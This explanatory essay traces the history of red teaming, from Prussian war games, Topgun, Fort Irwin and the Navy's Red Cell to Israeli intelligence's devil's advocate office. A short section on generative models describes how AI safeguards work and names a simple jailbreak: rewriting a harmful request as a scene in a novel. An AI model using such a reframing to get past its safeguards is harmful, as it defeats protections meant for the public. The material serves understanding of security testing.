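# Red teaming from war games and computer security to generative AI: its origins, adoption and limits

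## What is a red team?

A red team is a group that an organisation sets up to challenge it. The group may play the organisation's adversary in a game, try to break into its buildings or computers, or argue against the assumptions behind its plans. Armed forces, intelligence agencies, police departments and companies all use red teams. The name goes back to the Cold War, when red stood for the Soviet side. From about 2020, the developers of large AI models also began using red teams to find out what harm a user might get a model to do.

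Organisations need red teams because "you cannot grade your own homework," as Micah Zenko, a security scholar who interviewed more than 200 people for a book on the subject, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Red Team* conference call. People who wrote a strategy tend to be strongly attached to it. Colleagues who work together long enough come to think alike, even if their backgrounds differ. Staff who do see a problem often keep quiet, more often because they think speaking up is pointless than because they fear retaliation. A group with some distance from the organisation is less prone to these problems.

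### Definitions and types

A usefully broad definition comes from the Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003). The board is a committee that advises the US Department of Defense. In its account an enterprise establishes a red team to challenge aspects of its own plans, programmes and assumptions, and this deliberate challenge sets red teaming apart from other tools of management, though the board concedes that the boundary is not sharp. Members can come from inside or outside, for a few weeks or for years. The board also treats the team as only one element of a process, which includes whom the team reports to, how it deals with the people it is challenging, and what the enterprise does with the results. (Several of the typical failures it lists lie there, such as a team too remote from the decision to affect it.)

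The board distinguishes three types of red team by role. A *surrogate adversary* stands in for an enemy or a competitor. Examples include army units that play the enemy in training, people who attack a computer system to see whether they can compromise it, and engineers who try to invent counters to a weapon that the United States has yet to buy. Some surrogate adversaries don't imitate a particular opponent. Since the early 1970s, analysts in a US Navy programme have looked for ways to threaten the Navy's own ballistic missile submarines, starting from what physics and technology allow rather than from the habits and culture of any given opponent.

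A *devil's advocate* criticises the organisation's assumptions and plans, and sometimes offers alternatives. The board's example is the 1998 commission on the ballistic missile threat to the United States, which Donald Rumsfeld chaired. Its members had the same data as the intelligence agencies, but identified other ways adversaries might acquire a missile and reached different conclusions about the danger.

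The board's remaining type of red team is a *source of independent judgement*, typically an advisory board of people who have held senior posts in industry or government. Such a group is a sounding board for its sponsor and need not imitate an enemy or argue a contrary case.

Many people would not call that last group a red team. The computer security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a red team much more narrowly, as people authorised and organised to emulate a potential adversary's attack on an enterprise's security. A glossary from the University at Albany (2019) also ties red teaming to simulating an adversary's decisions or behaviour. Either definition excludes the advisory board, and probably the Rumsfeld commission. In *Red Team*, a review of Zenko's book for a US military journal, Cancian (2017) reports that the term most commonly means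 something else, a branch of alternative analysis that looks at a problem from an adversary's point of view. So two people who disagree about whether an exercise was red teaming may agree on every fact about it and differ only in how they define the term.

Zenko (2015), in *Red Team*, views red teaming about as broadly as the board does but sorts it by technique.

In a *simulation*, people rehearse the ways an event could go wrong before it happens. Zenko described one at the Council on Foreign Relations' launch of his book *Red Team*. Before the New York marathon, the city's police commissioner gathers 40 or 50 people, including police commanders, the FBI and the race organisers, and gives them invented situations, such as a drone over the bridge with a package under it or a hundred runners fainting at mile 16. They have to respond with the resources they would have on the day. At the session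 Zenko watched, officers who had guarded the race for years learned that the organisers could divert it at any point and had alternate finish lines ready.

A *vulnerability probe* is an attempt to get past a real defence. According to Zenko, the US Department of Homeland Security had office staff try to smuggle fake weapons and explosives through the checkpoints of six airports in 2015. They succeeded in 67 of 70 attempts. If they really were office workers, practised smugglers would presumably do at least as well.

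*Alternative analysis* covers efforts to step outside the organisation's usual way of thinking. Zenko gives the example of a drug company whose patent is about to expire. It hires outsiders who have its managers play rival firms, regulators and customers, because managers miss a lot when they try to work out on their own how those groups will react.

The two schemes overlap only partly. The board's surrogate adversary can work through a simulation or a probe. The drug company's managers play competitors, which the board would count as surrogate work, but Zenko classes the exercise as alternative analysis. The marathon rehearsal doesn't need an adversary, since it could simulate a heatwave instead of a terrorist attack. In all these techniques, someone other than the plan's owner chooses the awkward question.

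### One port, three exercises

Suppose a port authority runs a container terminal, a fuel dock and a ferry berth. It has a written plan for defending the harbour, a yearly assessment of who might threaten it, and a computer network that tracks every container in the yard. Its director decides to have the plan, the assessment and the network challenged.

Someone must first write a threat model, a statement of who might attack, what they want, what they can do and what the port must protect. The IETF, which sets technical standards for the internet, emphasizes the capabilities that a designer assumes the attacker has. NIST's definition of *threat modeling* also covers the defender. Deciding what to protect can be hard. In *Why cybersecurity's future may be in the hands of the devil's advocate*, an interview in The Parallax, Zenko says red teams begin by saying to the client, "Tell me what's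 most important to you", and find that the client often has no settled answer. A client may name profits first, then reconsider when the team asks about customers' data.

The threat model also sets how strong the red side may be. Zenko reports a lesson from a former member of the Navy SEALs, the US Navy's commandos, who break into guarded American sites to test them. If the testers arrive with a force that no plausible enemy could assemble, the defenders lose and learn nothing, so the testers start with crude methods and work up. The US missile defence programme deliberately created a weak adversary, which could show what an unsophisticated opponent was able to do in a way that a team of veteran weapons designers could not. The Defense Science Board describes small groups of young officers and civilians with recent engineering degrees and no secret information about the system, who were asked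 to design countermeasures using commercial electronics and standard machine tools. Several of their devices worked in flight tests.

The port's director settles on saboteurs who want to close the harbour for a week. They have a dozen people, two small boats and no help from inside.

**The war game.** The harbour master, the head of security, a police commander and the ferry operator sit in one room with the defence plan. They are the blue team, the side under test. In another room, five retired coastguard and police officers play the saboteurs, the red team. A white cell of umpires sets the rules, judges what each move achieves and can halt the game. (NIST calls this group the *White Team* and adds that the same people usually draw the lessons afterwards.) Red opens with a false bomb threat at the ferry berth, and Blue sends its only patrol boat. Red then sinks a barge in the main channel,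 and the white cell rules that the wreck will stop large ships for four days. Meanwhile, the harbour master and the police wait for each other to close the channel, because each has a plan that gives the job to the other.

A careful reader might have caught that by comparing the two plans, but nobody had. No reader would have seen how a single hoax call could pull the patrol boat out of position at the worst moment. A game exposes faults of timing and coordination because people have to act in sequence against an opponent who responds to their moves. But it leaves many assumptions untested. The umpires assumed that the port's computers would keep running, and everyone in both rooms assumed that saboteurs were the enemy to worry about.

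**The contested assessment.** Here the blue team is the two analysts who wrote the port's threat assessment, and the red team is two outsiders with the same files. The analysts concluded that the danger is at sea. The outsiders argue that a smuggling ring with port employees on its payroll would explain the evidence at least as well. Containers went missing for a day and came back, three guards resigned in one month, and drug seizures rose at neighbouring ports. Such a ring would want the harbour to stay open and quiet. The patrol boat would be useless against it, and the fence would not keep out smugglers who already work inside the port.

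The outsiders may be wrong that the ring exists, but they have shown that the defence plan and the war game both assumed attackers would come from outside. The players in the game could hardly have noticed this assumption, because it was part of the scenario they were given.

**The network attack** is a vulnerability probe, known in computer security as a penetration test: an authorised attempt to break into a defined system to find its weaknesses. NIST uses *red team exercise* for something wider, an attempt under realistic conditions to compromise an organisation's missions or business processes (NIST). The blue team is now the port's computer staff. Before the start, the director and the testers sign rules of engagement, a written agreement on what the testers may attack, how, when, and whom they must tell. The rules also give the testers authority to act within them without asking again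 (NIST, *Rules of Engagement (ROE)*). For two weeks the testers may attack the office network and the container database and may send deceptive emails to employees. They may not touch the crane controls, and if they find traces of a real intruder they must stop and phone the head of security.

The director tells almost nobody. NIST's second definition of "white team" covers the few people who know about an unannounced test in advance, observe it and keep it within bounds. Secrecy matters because a warning spoils the result. Zenko told The Parallax that some organisations had installed new intrusion monitors, or sent their employees alarming notices about fraudulent emails, just before the testers arrived.

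The testers get in with a password belonging to the firm that maintains the cranes. (Real thieves entered the network of the American retailer Target in a similar way, through a heating and air-conditioning contractor.) From there they reach the container database, mark one container as cleared for collection, take a screenshot and change the record back. The port now has proof of a weakness in its own system, which neither an umpire's ruling nor an analyst's argument could have provided, and it can close the contractor's account that afternoon. The test doesn't show who would want to use such a route. It would also have missed the confusion over who closes the channel, because that isn't a weakness in the computer system.

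The findings are connected. A stolen container release is worth much more to a smuggler than to a saboteur, so the testers' screenshot makes the outsiders' story more pressing. The director now has grounds to rewrite the threat model, and the red side gets an accomplice in the control room in the next war game.

### Generative models and their safeguards

A generative model is an AI model trained to produce text, images or other content in reply to a request. A text model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers. In training, a program adjusts these numbers over an enormous body of text until the model predicts well which fragment of text comes next. Further training then teaches it to answer questions and follow instructions. Engineers do not write its behaviour as rules that they could later correct one by one. The model composes a reply fragment by fragment, usually with an element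 of chance, so the same request can bring different replies. Many models can also search the web, run programs and operate other software for the user. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that a developer uses to try to stop a model from doing harm or giving harmful help. Training leads the model to refuse certain requests, such as one for the recipe of a nerve agent. Filters check what goes in and what comes out, and block some of it. Monitoring looks for patterns of abuse across many conversations, so that the developer can close an account. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, and it can be as simple as the same request rewritten as a scene in a novel.

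Much of the port's vocabulary seems to fit such a model. The developer's staff are the blue team, a threat model can describe the people who might misuse the system, and written rules can limit what testers do. Other parts fit less easily. The port's testers had a named database to attack and found a single account to close, whereas a model accepts almost any sentence a person can write, and its weaknesses lie in the same numerical parameters as its abilities. Which parts of red teaming, as soldiers, intelligence analysts and computer security testers developed it, carry over to such a system?

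## How did war games come to include an enemy who plays to win?

The port's war game, with two sides in separate rooms and umpires between them, follows a pattern that Prussian officers developed in the early nineteenth century. Earlier war games closely resembled chess. *Europe’s Earliest Kriegsspiel?* (Wintjes, 2015) describes one that Johann Christian Hellwig, who taught young officers in Brunswick, published in 1780. Its figures moved from square to square and took any piece within range, so a player could predict the result of every attack.

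### The Prussian Kriegsspiel

Georg Leopold von Reisswitz, a Prussian nobleman, built a more realistic Kriegsspiel (German for "war game") for the royal family in 1812. His table with its porcelain landscape was far too expensive to copy, but his son, an artillery officer, replaced it with an ordinary topographical map. The son's rules appeared in 1824, and that summer sets went out to the Prussian regiments. According to Wintjes, the son based the effects of gunfire on measurements of real weapons that General Scharnhorst had published in 1813.

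Two teams of officers command imaginary armies. The umpire tells each team what it knows of the situation, which troops it has and what it must achieve. Players never touch the pieces. They write orders, and the umpire decides how real troops would carry them out, moves the pieces himself and puts on the map only the troops that both sides can see. (It is unclear who first thought of the umpire. Many accounts credit the son, but Schuurman (2019), in *A Game of Contexts*, finds an umpire and separate rooms in the father's version.)

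Each turn represents two minutes of battle. Suppose Blue has a line of infantry across a road, and Red has guns on a facing hill and a cavalry squadron behind a wood. Both sides hand in their orders. Blue orders its infantry to hold the road. Red orders its guns to fire at the centre of the line and its cavalry to ride round the wood and wait for an opening.

The umpire starts with movement. In one turn a squadron covers 400 paces over open ground, 250 through light forest or 100 uphill. Red's riders go 400 paces, but the wood still hides them, so the umpire leaves their piece off the map and Blue doesn't learn they exist.

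Next, the umpire rolls for the artillery. The set has five dice, each for different circumstances, and this roll uses the one for artillery in good conditions. If the roll takes 15 points from a Blue half-battalion that began with 450 men and 90 points, the unit has lost a sixth of its strength, or 75 men. The umpire moves a pin 15 places down the table of losses and replaces the piece with one five-sixths as wide, which leaves a gap in Blue's line.

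Blue's officer on the spot writes a note asking for reserves. A rider would need time to deliver it, so the umpire may keep the note for a turn or two. He may also rule that it was lost, or hand it to Red. If Red's cavalry reaches the gap before the reserves do, the umpire rolls dice to decide the hand-to-hand fighting.

Each player therefore faced someone who hid his intentions and had a mission of his own. But neither colour was "the enemy" in the later sense. Both teams were Prussian officers in training, and Schuurman reports that the designers wanted them to play to learn rather than to win. Not all officers played that way. One game in the Twenty-Fourth Infantry Regiment ended in a drunken brawl, and the regiment gave up playing. The army only gradually began to use the games to test particular war plans as well.

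### From loss tables to the umpire's judgement

By the 1870s many officers found the tables slow and their results odd. Klemens Meckel, a lieutenant who had fought in the war against France, gave an example in 1873 that Schuurman retells. Three red platoons attack two entrenched blue ones across an open field. Red loses a third of its men on the way, which leaves the two sides equal in number, and the rules then give Red a good chance of winning the fight at the trench. Meckel thought this absurd, because the attackers would have lost heart long before a third of them had fallen. He wanted the umpire to reassess Red's morale after each stage of the attack and, as it sank, lower Red's odds from "medium" to "small" or "smallest". This was more realistic, but it slowed the game further.

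Julius von Verdy du Vernois, an officer on the Prussian General Staff, offered a simpler remedy in 1876 when he published a game with no dice, tables or detailed rules. He modelled it on the staff ride, an exercise in which officers travelled over real ground and commanded troops who weren't there. The umpire decided each fight as he saw fit and had to give his reasons in the discussion afterwards. This "free" Kriegsspiel became the usual German form, though officers continued to play the older "rigid" one.

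The choice between a table and a free umpire matters most to a side that wants to try something unusual. With a table, Red can work out its odds before it attacks, and an umpire who dislikes the idea cannot overrule a lucky roll. But Red may also win through a fault in the table, as Meckel's platoons do, and it may be unable to try a manoeuvre for which nobody wrote a rule. A free umpire can allow that manoeuvre, but he can also reject it if he shares Blue's belief that no sensible enemy would attempt it.

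A free game is only as fair as its umpire. Some contemporaries thought ordinary regiments should keep the rigid rules because they had fewer good umpires than the General Staff. A history at opanalytics.ca describes two later problems. After the veterans of the 1860s and 1870s retired, their successors could not give rulings with the same credibility. An umpire might also feel obliged to give way to a player who outranked him.

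Foreign armies took little interest until Prussia defeated France in 1871. Vego (2012) writes in *German War Gaming* that most of the major militaries had adopted the German type of game by the end of the century. However, armies did not always act on the results. Schuurman mentions that before 1914 the German and Russian general staffs both used free games to test a clash in East Prussia much like the one that opened the war there. They drew similar conclusions, but only the Germans prepared accordingly, which some writers count among the reasons for the German victory at Tannenberg.

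### Newport between the wars

According to CIMSEC's *Interwar-Period Gaming Today for Conflicts Tomorrow*, American naval officers played hundreds of war games at the Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, between 1919 and 1941. In many of the games, they worked through versions of Plan Orange, the American plan for a war with Japan.

Newport's games were always two-sided. In a talk published by the Hoover Institution, a speaker who had compared the college's records with the Navy's planning files explains that students played both sides because the aim was to teach them to outthink an enemy. The British, and the speaker suspects the Japanese too, used war games more to simulate their own plans and see what could go wrong. In that kind of game the enemy was there to test Blue's plan, whereas a Newport student who commanded the Japanese fleet was trying to beat a classmate.

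There is some evidence that the games changed real plans. According to another Hoover Institution account, the evaluator's comments on the "Big Game" of 1933 led the Chief of Naval Operations, the head of the US Navy, to revise the plan for a Pacific war into the one the Navy carried out in 1943–45. The college also advised him on the design of carriers and cruisers.

Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet during the war and had studied at Newport in 1922–23, later made the more famous but weaker claim that nothing in the war had surprised him except the kamikaze attacks. Sea History (2020) points out that he was speaking to the Naval War College and playing to his audience. With hundreds of games, it is also easy to find one that resembles whatever happened. A writer for the Hoover Institution argues, by contrast, that the games did not predict the war, which turned out fundamentally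 different from what the players had anticipated, but gave officers the habit of adapting. That seems the safer claim, since it doesn't require any single game to have been right.

### The map exercises before Midway

The best-known story of an umpire cheating the red side comes from the Japanese navy, which had learned war gaming from German officers. In May 1942 its commanders played through their coming attack on Midway, an American-held atoll in the Pacific, with Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki as senior umpire. In the usual account, the dice let bombers from Midway sink two Japanese carriers, but Ugaki reduced the hits so that only one sank, and later allowed that one back into play. A month later, the Americans sank four Japanese carriers in the real battle. Writers now use the story as a warning about umpires who protect a plan, often alongside the American exercise Millennium Challenge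 2002.

The episode proves less than the usual story suggests. Bombers based on the island did the damage in the game, but they achieved very little in the battle, where dive bombers from American carriers sank the Japanese ships. Ugaki was arguably right that the dice rolls had given the island's bombers too much success. An umpire may also have an honest reason to refloat a ship, since players can't rehearse the rest of the campaign with a fleet that has lost its carriers on the first day.

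As a result of the games, Admiral Nagumo, who commanded the carriers, was under orders to keep half of his torpedo bombers armed against ships in case American carriers appeared unexpectedly. But on the morning of the battle he began to rearm them for a second strike on the island, shortly before a scout plane reported the American fleet. Stricter umpiring of the games in May could not have prevented that decision.

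The Japanese navy's use of its games is a better target for criticism. CIMSEC reports that planners changed parts of the attack on Pearl Harbor because of games, but that games did not make leaders look harder at a critical element of the Midway campaign. On the Hoover Institution speaker's reading, the players carried out their operation and then asked whether anything could go wrong with it. A red commander like those at Newport would have started by working out where to put his own carriers to catch Nagumo's. An ambush planned that way might have been harder to dismiss than a lucky roll by a few bombers, although Ugaki could have overruled him too.

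### Political games in the Cold War

A table of losses could not show whether Moscow would back down over Berlin. In the mid-1950s, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an institute that worked largely for the US Air Force, began to play games about diplomacy as well as combat. Herbert Goldhamer and Hans Speier had specialists on each country act as its government. Referees could reject a move that the government could not have made, and "Nature" supplied events outside anyone's control, such as the death of a leader. The format resembled Verdy's free game, but the players represented governments instead of commanding battalions.

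The US Joint Chiefs of Staff ran similar politico-military games at the Pentagon in the 1960s. In the 1964 Sigma games on Vietnam, the players representing Hanoi responded to American escalation by escalating too, and did not give way under bombing. The United States began a sustained bombing campaign the following year.

These games made it harder to say what "playing to win" meant. An officer playing a cavalry commander knows roughly what the other side wants, but an American playing the Soviet leadership has to guess what it would count as a victory and how much it would sacrifice for one. If he guesses wrong, he may play brilliantly and still mislead Blue about how the Soviets would act.

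### Where the name comes from

Zenko told The Parallax that the term "red team" comes from the red of the Soviet Red Army. He dates it to the 1960s, when people at Harvard, at RAND and in Defence Secretary Robert McNamara's Pentagon were applying game theory and war games to adversaries they had incomplete information about. Another common explanation traces the colours to Prussian game pieces. Both explanations could be true if the colours are older than the phrase, as the evidence suggests.

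In Schuurman's retelling, Meckel's example of 1873 already has red platoons attacking blue ones. H. G. Wells's *Little Wars* (1913), a book of rules for battles with toy soldiers, is firmer evidence because its own wording survives. The list of illustrations in the text reproduced by Scholarly Editing includes a "Red Army", a "Blue Army" and red cavalry charging blue guns. The book appeared four years before the Russian Revolution, and red was simply one of the two sides. In the colour code that American planners used between the wars, Red was Britain and Orange was Japan, so red did not automatically mean the most likely enemy there either.

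The phrase "red team", as a name for a group with its own task, dates from at least the early 1960s. McNamara set up a red team and a blue team to examine which company should receive the contract for an experimental aircraft. Analysts also used the two colours to model negotiations over an arms control treaty and judge how effective the treaty would be. Red could naturally stand for the Soviet Union in the treaty study, but it is hard to see how it could in a contest between American manufacturers, so the name did not always refer to the Soviet Union, even in its earliest documented uses. Most likely, American analysts borrowed a pair of colours already familiar to war gamers, and the Cold War made red the obvious one for the opponent.

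Calling an opponent a red team did not guarantee that it could think for itself. Sandoz (2001) specified in *Red Teaming* that a red team is "not a scripted opponent but an adaptive adversary". He had led the red side in an American experiment on finding and destroying mobile missile launchers, where his team worked out ways to counter the blue side's methods. He warned that large institutions dislike surprises, which an adaptive opponent is bound to produce. He cited as precedents the Army and Navy units that already played the enemy against real troops and aircrews.

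## What did armed forces learn from full-time opposing forces?

The US services set up the permanent enemy units that Sandoz cited, known as opposing forces, after their fighter crews did much worse over North Vietnam than anyone had expected. According to Angevine's *Adapting to Disruption* (2020), American crews shot down 118 of North Vietnam's Soviet-built MiG fighters between 1965 and 1968 and lost 55 aircraft of their own, a ratio of about two to one. The Air Force had achieved almost fourteen to one in the later part of the Korean War.

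Peacetime tests had been too easy. They led the services to expect the Sparrow, a radar-guided missile, to hit its target 71 per cent of the time, but fewer than 9 per cent of those fired in 1965–68 brought down an aircraft. Testers had aimed almost all their missiles at high-flying drones that did not manoeuvre, and had blamed failures on poor maintenance or a badly run test. Training had similar faults. Until 1962, an Air Force fighter pilot's six-month cycle included more than 100 ground-attack missions and only six against other aircraft. Pilots practised against aircraft like their own, and commanders restricted hard manoeuvres to prevent crashes. They had good reason to, as the Air Force's annual aircraft losses fell from 824 in 1951 to 262 in 1965.

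In 1968 the head of the Navy ordered Captain Frank Ault to investigate everything from how the aircraft were made to how the pilots were prepared. Ault found no single cause. Most of his report dealt with missiles, but a small part recommended a school for air combat.

### The Navy Fighter Weapons School

The Navy set up the school, better known as Topgun, at Miramar in California in late 1968, and the first class graduated in April 1969. The school trained a small number of experienced crews, who then returned to teach their squadrons. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Topgun Getting It Right* describes how, once the course was established, instructors flew small American aircraft, the A-4 and the F-5, to imitate the MiG-17 and the MiG-21. The students' own F-4 Phantom was a heavy interceptor that could not turn as tightly as a MiG, so a crew that tried to out-turn the instructor could expect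 to lose.

Nobody fired live missiles, so the crews had to work out afterwards who would have shot whom. Without instruments, the first pilot to reach the blackboard tended to win the argument. The Defense Science Board's *Training Superiority & Training Surprise* (2001) says this ended with instrumented ranges, which record a fight so that instructors can replay it. The school's instructors also practised reviewing fights, which meant remembering exactly what had happened, finding the mistake and pointing it out tactfully. A new instructor needed about a year on the staff before he contributed much.

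### What the kill ratios can prove

Air combat resumed in 1972. Over the last 13 months of the war, Navy F-4 squadrons shot down 24 MiGs and lost two aircraft, a ratio of 12 to 1. The Air Force, which had no school like Topgun, shot down 48 and lost 24, still a ratio of 2 to 1. The Defense Science Board calls this one of the best experiments in the history of warfare, "albeit an unintentional one", and attributes the Navy's improvement to Topgun.

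But the Navy changed much more than its training. Its new version of the Sidewinder, a heat-seeking missile, scored 23 kills in 50 shots, while the Air Force's new version scored four in 31. Navy controllers on ships off the coast had long practice in guiding fighters towards MiGs, and Navy crews kept returning to the war. The Air Force sent nobody on a second tour until every pilot had done one, so its fighter pilots' average experience in their type of aircraft fell from more than 500 hours in 1965 to 240 in 1968. Better warning alone seems to have helped a good deal. After the Air Force opened a centre in August 1972 that told pilots where the MiGs were, its kill ratio rose to almost 4 to 1.

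The school's graduates scored most of the Navy's kills in 1972, according to *Topgun in the Mid-1980s*, an account on a website about the school. But the school had asked squadrons to send their best crews, who might have scored most of the kills anyway. The Navy's kill ratio is also based on only two losses. Two more would have cut it to 6 to 1, still three times the Air Force's.

Even so, the school probably deserves much of the credit. Some of the missile advantage came from training, since Topgun instructors told students to avoid the unreliable Sparrow, and the Navy scored 23 of its 24 kills with Sidewinders. In postwar interviews, Air Force crews, who had no reason to favor the Navy, named training as the most important reason for the Navy's success. Angevine also concludes that training was the key difference. Navy pilots returning from a second tour said that fighting MiGs was like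 Topgun, but that the MiG pilots weren't half as good as their Topgun opponents.

### Aggressor squadrons and Red Flag

The Air Force formed its first aggressor squadron at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada in October 1972, too late for the Vietnam War. Its pilots flew the T-38, a trainer that resembled the MiG-21 in size and performance. In 1975 a group of officers proposed a larger exercise, Red Flag, in which fighter squadrons would take turns fighting the aggressors over the instrumented test range at Nellis.

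These officers knew of research indicating that most combat losses occurred in a pilot's first ten missions. Red Flag was meant to give novices the equivalent of those missions without the danger. An earlier analyst, H. K. Weiss, had found that a pilot with five kills had a 95 per cent chance of winning his next decisive fight, while a novice had less than an even chance. Weiss thought this was because the weaker pilots had already died. If that were the whole explanation, practice fights would do little good, because they would not turn a poor pilot into an ace. The Defense Science Board takes the Navy's results as evidence that pilots can learn much of the skill that separates the two groups.

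### The National Training Center

The Army wanted the same kind of practice for whole battalions and brigades. In the early 1980s it opened the National Training Center at Fort Irwin, on nearly 640,000 acres of Californian desert. American soldiers stationed there played a Soviet regiment, the "32d Guards", and drove Sheridan tanks modified to look like Soviet vehicles (Air Force Magazine, 1989). Units from elsewhere came for about two weeks to fight them. The regiment knew the terrain well, so visiting units could usually expect to lose.

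Earlier, umpires had to decide who died in a mock battle. The U.S. Army Research Institute, which studies training, began work on a replacement for this system in 1971. In its method for infantry squads, a soldier looked through a telescopic sight, read the number on an opponent's helmet and called it out as he fired a blank. At Fort Irwin, each blank a soldier fired also set off a harmless laser pulse, and sensors on the target registered the hit. Other instruments tracked the vehicles. Human controllers still had to judge artillery fire, which a laser cannot imitate.

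An after-action review followed each battle. Participants discussed what had happened, why, and how the unit could do better. The institute intended the review to be objective and non-punitive. Suppose a company loses nine of its 14 tanks in a valley, and its commander thinks his gunners were slow. The replay shows that a red missile crew on a ridge made most of the kills. The scouts had reported the ridge clear, but the review reveals that they never climbed it because nobody had told them it mattered. More gunnery practice would not have solved this problem, but the next morning the company can send its scouts up the ridge first. The red commander also learns from the battle and may have moved his missiles by then.

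The parts of this process depend on each other. A skilled opponent finds weaknesses that the unit didn't know to look for, and an independent record stops the commander from explaining them away. The review then traces the loss to a decision that somebody can change, and another battle tests whether the change works. The process also requires superiors who expect units to lose, because a commander whose career could end with a defeat would have a strong reason to dispute the record.

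Practice also has to be recent. A study of 241 bombing runs at the Navy's training range in Fallon, Nevada, found that 14 hours of flying cut the average miss distance by more than two-thirds. Forty-five days later, the pilots were no more accurate than when they had arrived. But they may have relearned faster than they first learned. A carrier's air wing hit 30 per cent of its targets in its first week at Fallon and 70 per cent in its third. About four months later, over Iraq in 1998, it hit 40 per cent on the first night and 70 per cent by the third.

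### Evidence from Fort Irwin

According to the Defense Science Board, a unit's likelihood of winning an engagement rose over the two weeks in the desert by a factor of thirty for light infantry platoons, fifteen for teams that combined tanks and infantry, and five for regiments and brigades. (A thirtyfold rise in probability is possible only for a platoon that almost never won at first, so the board may mean the odds.) Because these figures come from the training site itself, they don't show how much of the gain was general improvement at war and how much was learning to beat one particular regiment on its home ground.

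RAND's researchers used the centre mainly to find out what units did badly. According to Goldsmith (1993), in *Quantifying the Battlefield*, they looked for places where training, doctrine and practice did not match, proposed a cause and checked it against the centre's records or data they gathered in the field. One study estimated how often ground troops fired on their own side. Grossman (1994), in *Battalion-Level Command and Control at the National Training Center*, found that battalion staffs had trouble making adequate plans, managing the preparations and influencing a battle once it had begun, problems that a firing range could not have exposed.

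*Measuring Mass and Speed at the National Training Center* compared archived battles and found that successful attackers had concentrated their forces more and closed with the enemy faster. This does not prove that speed won the battles, since an attacker who meets weak resistance can also move faster. The Army also wanted to use the centre to test new equipment and tactics, but Grossman (1995) warned in *Conducting Warfighting Experiments at the National Training Center* that one unit's visit is too small a sample for reliable numbers. He thought such experiments could still provide useful qualitative insights.

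It is harder to establish whether these skills carry over to war. Fletcher and Chatelier (2000), in *An Overview of Military Training*, call a full assessment of combat skill "both vital and impossible", because it would require a representative sample of wars. The Defense Science Board cites the Gulf War of 1991, when the Army won its first battle overwhelmingly after a decade of training at Fort Irwin. But the board also says the Army insisted that every unit it sent to the war had done well at Fort Irwin, which left no untrained units for comparison. The Army also had better equipment than the Iraqis.

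### Red Cell

In 1984 the Navy set up a red team to attack its own bases. Vice Admiral James Lyons thought the bases had grown complacent about terrorism, so he had Richard Marcinko, a former commander of the elite SEAL Team Six, form a secret unit that Marcinko called Red Cell. Thirteen of its 14 members came from his old team.

Red Cell found bases wide open. In June 1985 its members took a small boat flying a Soviet flag close enough to the submarine base at New London, Connecticut, to photograph the dry docks. They also planted mock explosives in a submarine's control room. That September, at Point Mugu in California, they left a stolen weapons carrier loaded with dummy bombs next to Air Force One, the president's aircraft. (Many of these stories rest partly on Marcinko's memoir, so the details deserve some caution.)

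The attacks also brought complaints. Marcinko had an altercation with the New London commander during the debriefing, and the commander wrote to Lyons about it. In March 1986, during an exercise at the Seal Beach weapons station in California, members of Red Cell seized the base's civilian security chief, Robert Sheridan, outside his home and held him in a motel for about 30 hours. Sheridan sued the government and said that his captors had beaten him. Mistreating him could not have exposed a weakness in the base's security, although kidnapping him might have.

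By then Lyons had left to command the Pacific Fleet, so Marcinko had lost his protector. The Navy later relieved Marcinko of duty, and he faced charges that included conspiracy and misappropriating funds. He said the charges were revenge by officers he had embarrassed, but a senior Navy official denied this. A federal court convicted him of conspiracy in 1990.

Red Cell was a highly skilled opponent, but it had little of what made Fort Irwin useful. Its own members filmed the attacks, and no independent controller stopped the men at the motel. It was also a less realistic opponent, because few terrorists could have assembled a dozen elite commandos.

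### Training against the wrong enemy

An opposing force can train troops well for an enemy they never fight. Before Vietnam, American fighter crews expected to shoot at slow Soviet bombers. Topgun corrected that, but by the mid-1980s critics accused Navy fliers of "preparing to fight the last war", according to the U.S. Naval Institute article. By then Soviet fighters could fire missiles head-on and find targets flying below them, and the school's small A-4s and F-5s could not imitate those fighters. Fort Irwin trained soldiers for a war in Europe. In 2003 Lieutenant General William Wallace said that the enemy his troops faced in Iraq, irregular fighters, was "different from the one we'd war-gamed against".

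Part of the difficulty is that an opposing force can follow the enemy's manual faithfully and still not fight as the enemy would. Sandoz gives the example of Serb forces in Kosovo, which used their air defences only sporadically. NATO therefore could not destroy those defences, and its aircraft had to stay at heights that made their bombing less accurate. A red commander is more likely to discover such a tactic in free play, where he can choose his own moves and is allowed to win, than when he has to follow Soviet doctrine.

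Even a red commander who is free to do anything can easily fall back on what his own service taught him. The Defense Science Board's 2003 report lists this "mirror imaging" among the typical failures of surrogate adversaries. The Air Force made mirror imaging more likely when it cut its aggressors from four squadrons in 1989 to fewer than a dozen old F-16s ten years later. By then, most of the "enemy" pilots at Red Flag were on loan from ordinary squadrons and flew the same kinds of aircraft as the pilots they were supposed to surprise. Air Force pilots had practised in much the same way before Vietnam.

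## What did intelligence agencies gain from arguing against themselves?

In the autumn of 1973, Israeli intelligence officers saw Egypt and Syria mass troops near the front lines but concluded that war was unlikely. They believed Egypt would not attack until it had the aircraft and missiles to strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. But Egypt's leaders had settled for a smaller war, in which their army would cross the Suez Canal and stay under cover of its anti-aircraft missiles.

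The attack came at about two in the afternoon on 6 October, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur. The Agranat Commission (1974), an inquiry led by Israel's chief justice, found that the country's leaders did not expect a full-scale war until early that morning, and even then the high command thought it would begin at six in the evening. The commission put most of the blame on the director of military intelligence and the head of his research department. It noted that this department was the only body in Israel doing intelligence research, so nobody else had the job of reading the same reports and reaching a different conclusion.

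### The devil's advocate office

According to Kuperwasser (2007), in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms*, the Israeli army's regional commands began to produce competing analyses after the war, and the Mossad, the foreign ministry and the internal security service set up analysis departments. The commission had also wanted the prime minister to appoint an adviser who would present a single intelligence opinion. The agencies and successive prime ministers opposed this, and attempts to introduce such an adviser were short-lived. This may have been for the best, because a single opinion could have hidden the disagreements that the new departments were supposed to produce.

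Israeli military intelligence also has an office to criticise its own assessments. The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later Lessons from Israel's October 7 Intelligence Failures* traces this devil's advocate unit to a recommendation of the Agranat Commission. Maarachot's *פרקליט השטן* gives the unit's nickname as *ipcha mistabra*, a phrase from Jewish religious scholarship that means roughly "the opposite is more likely".

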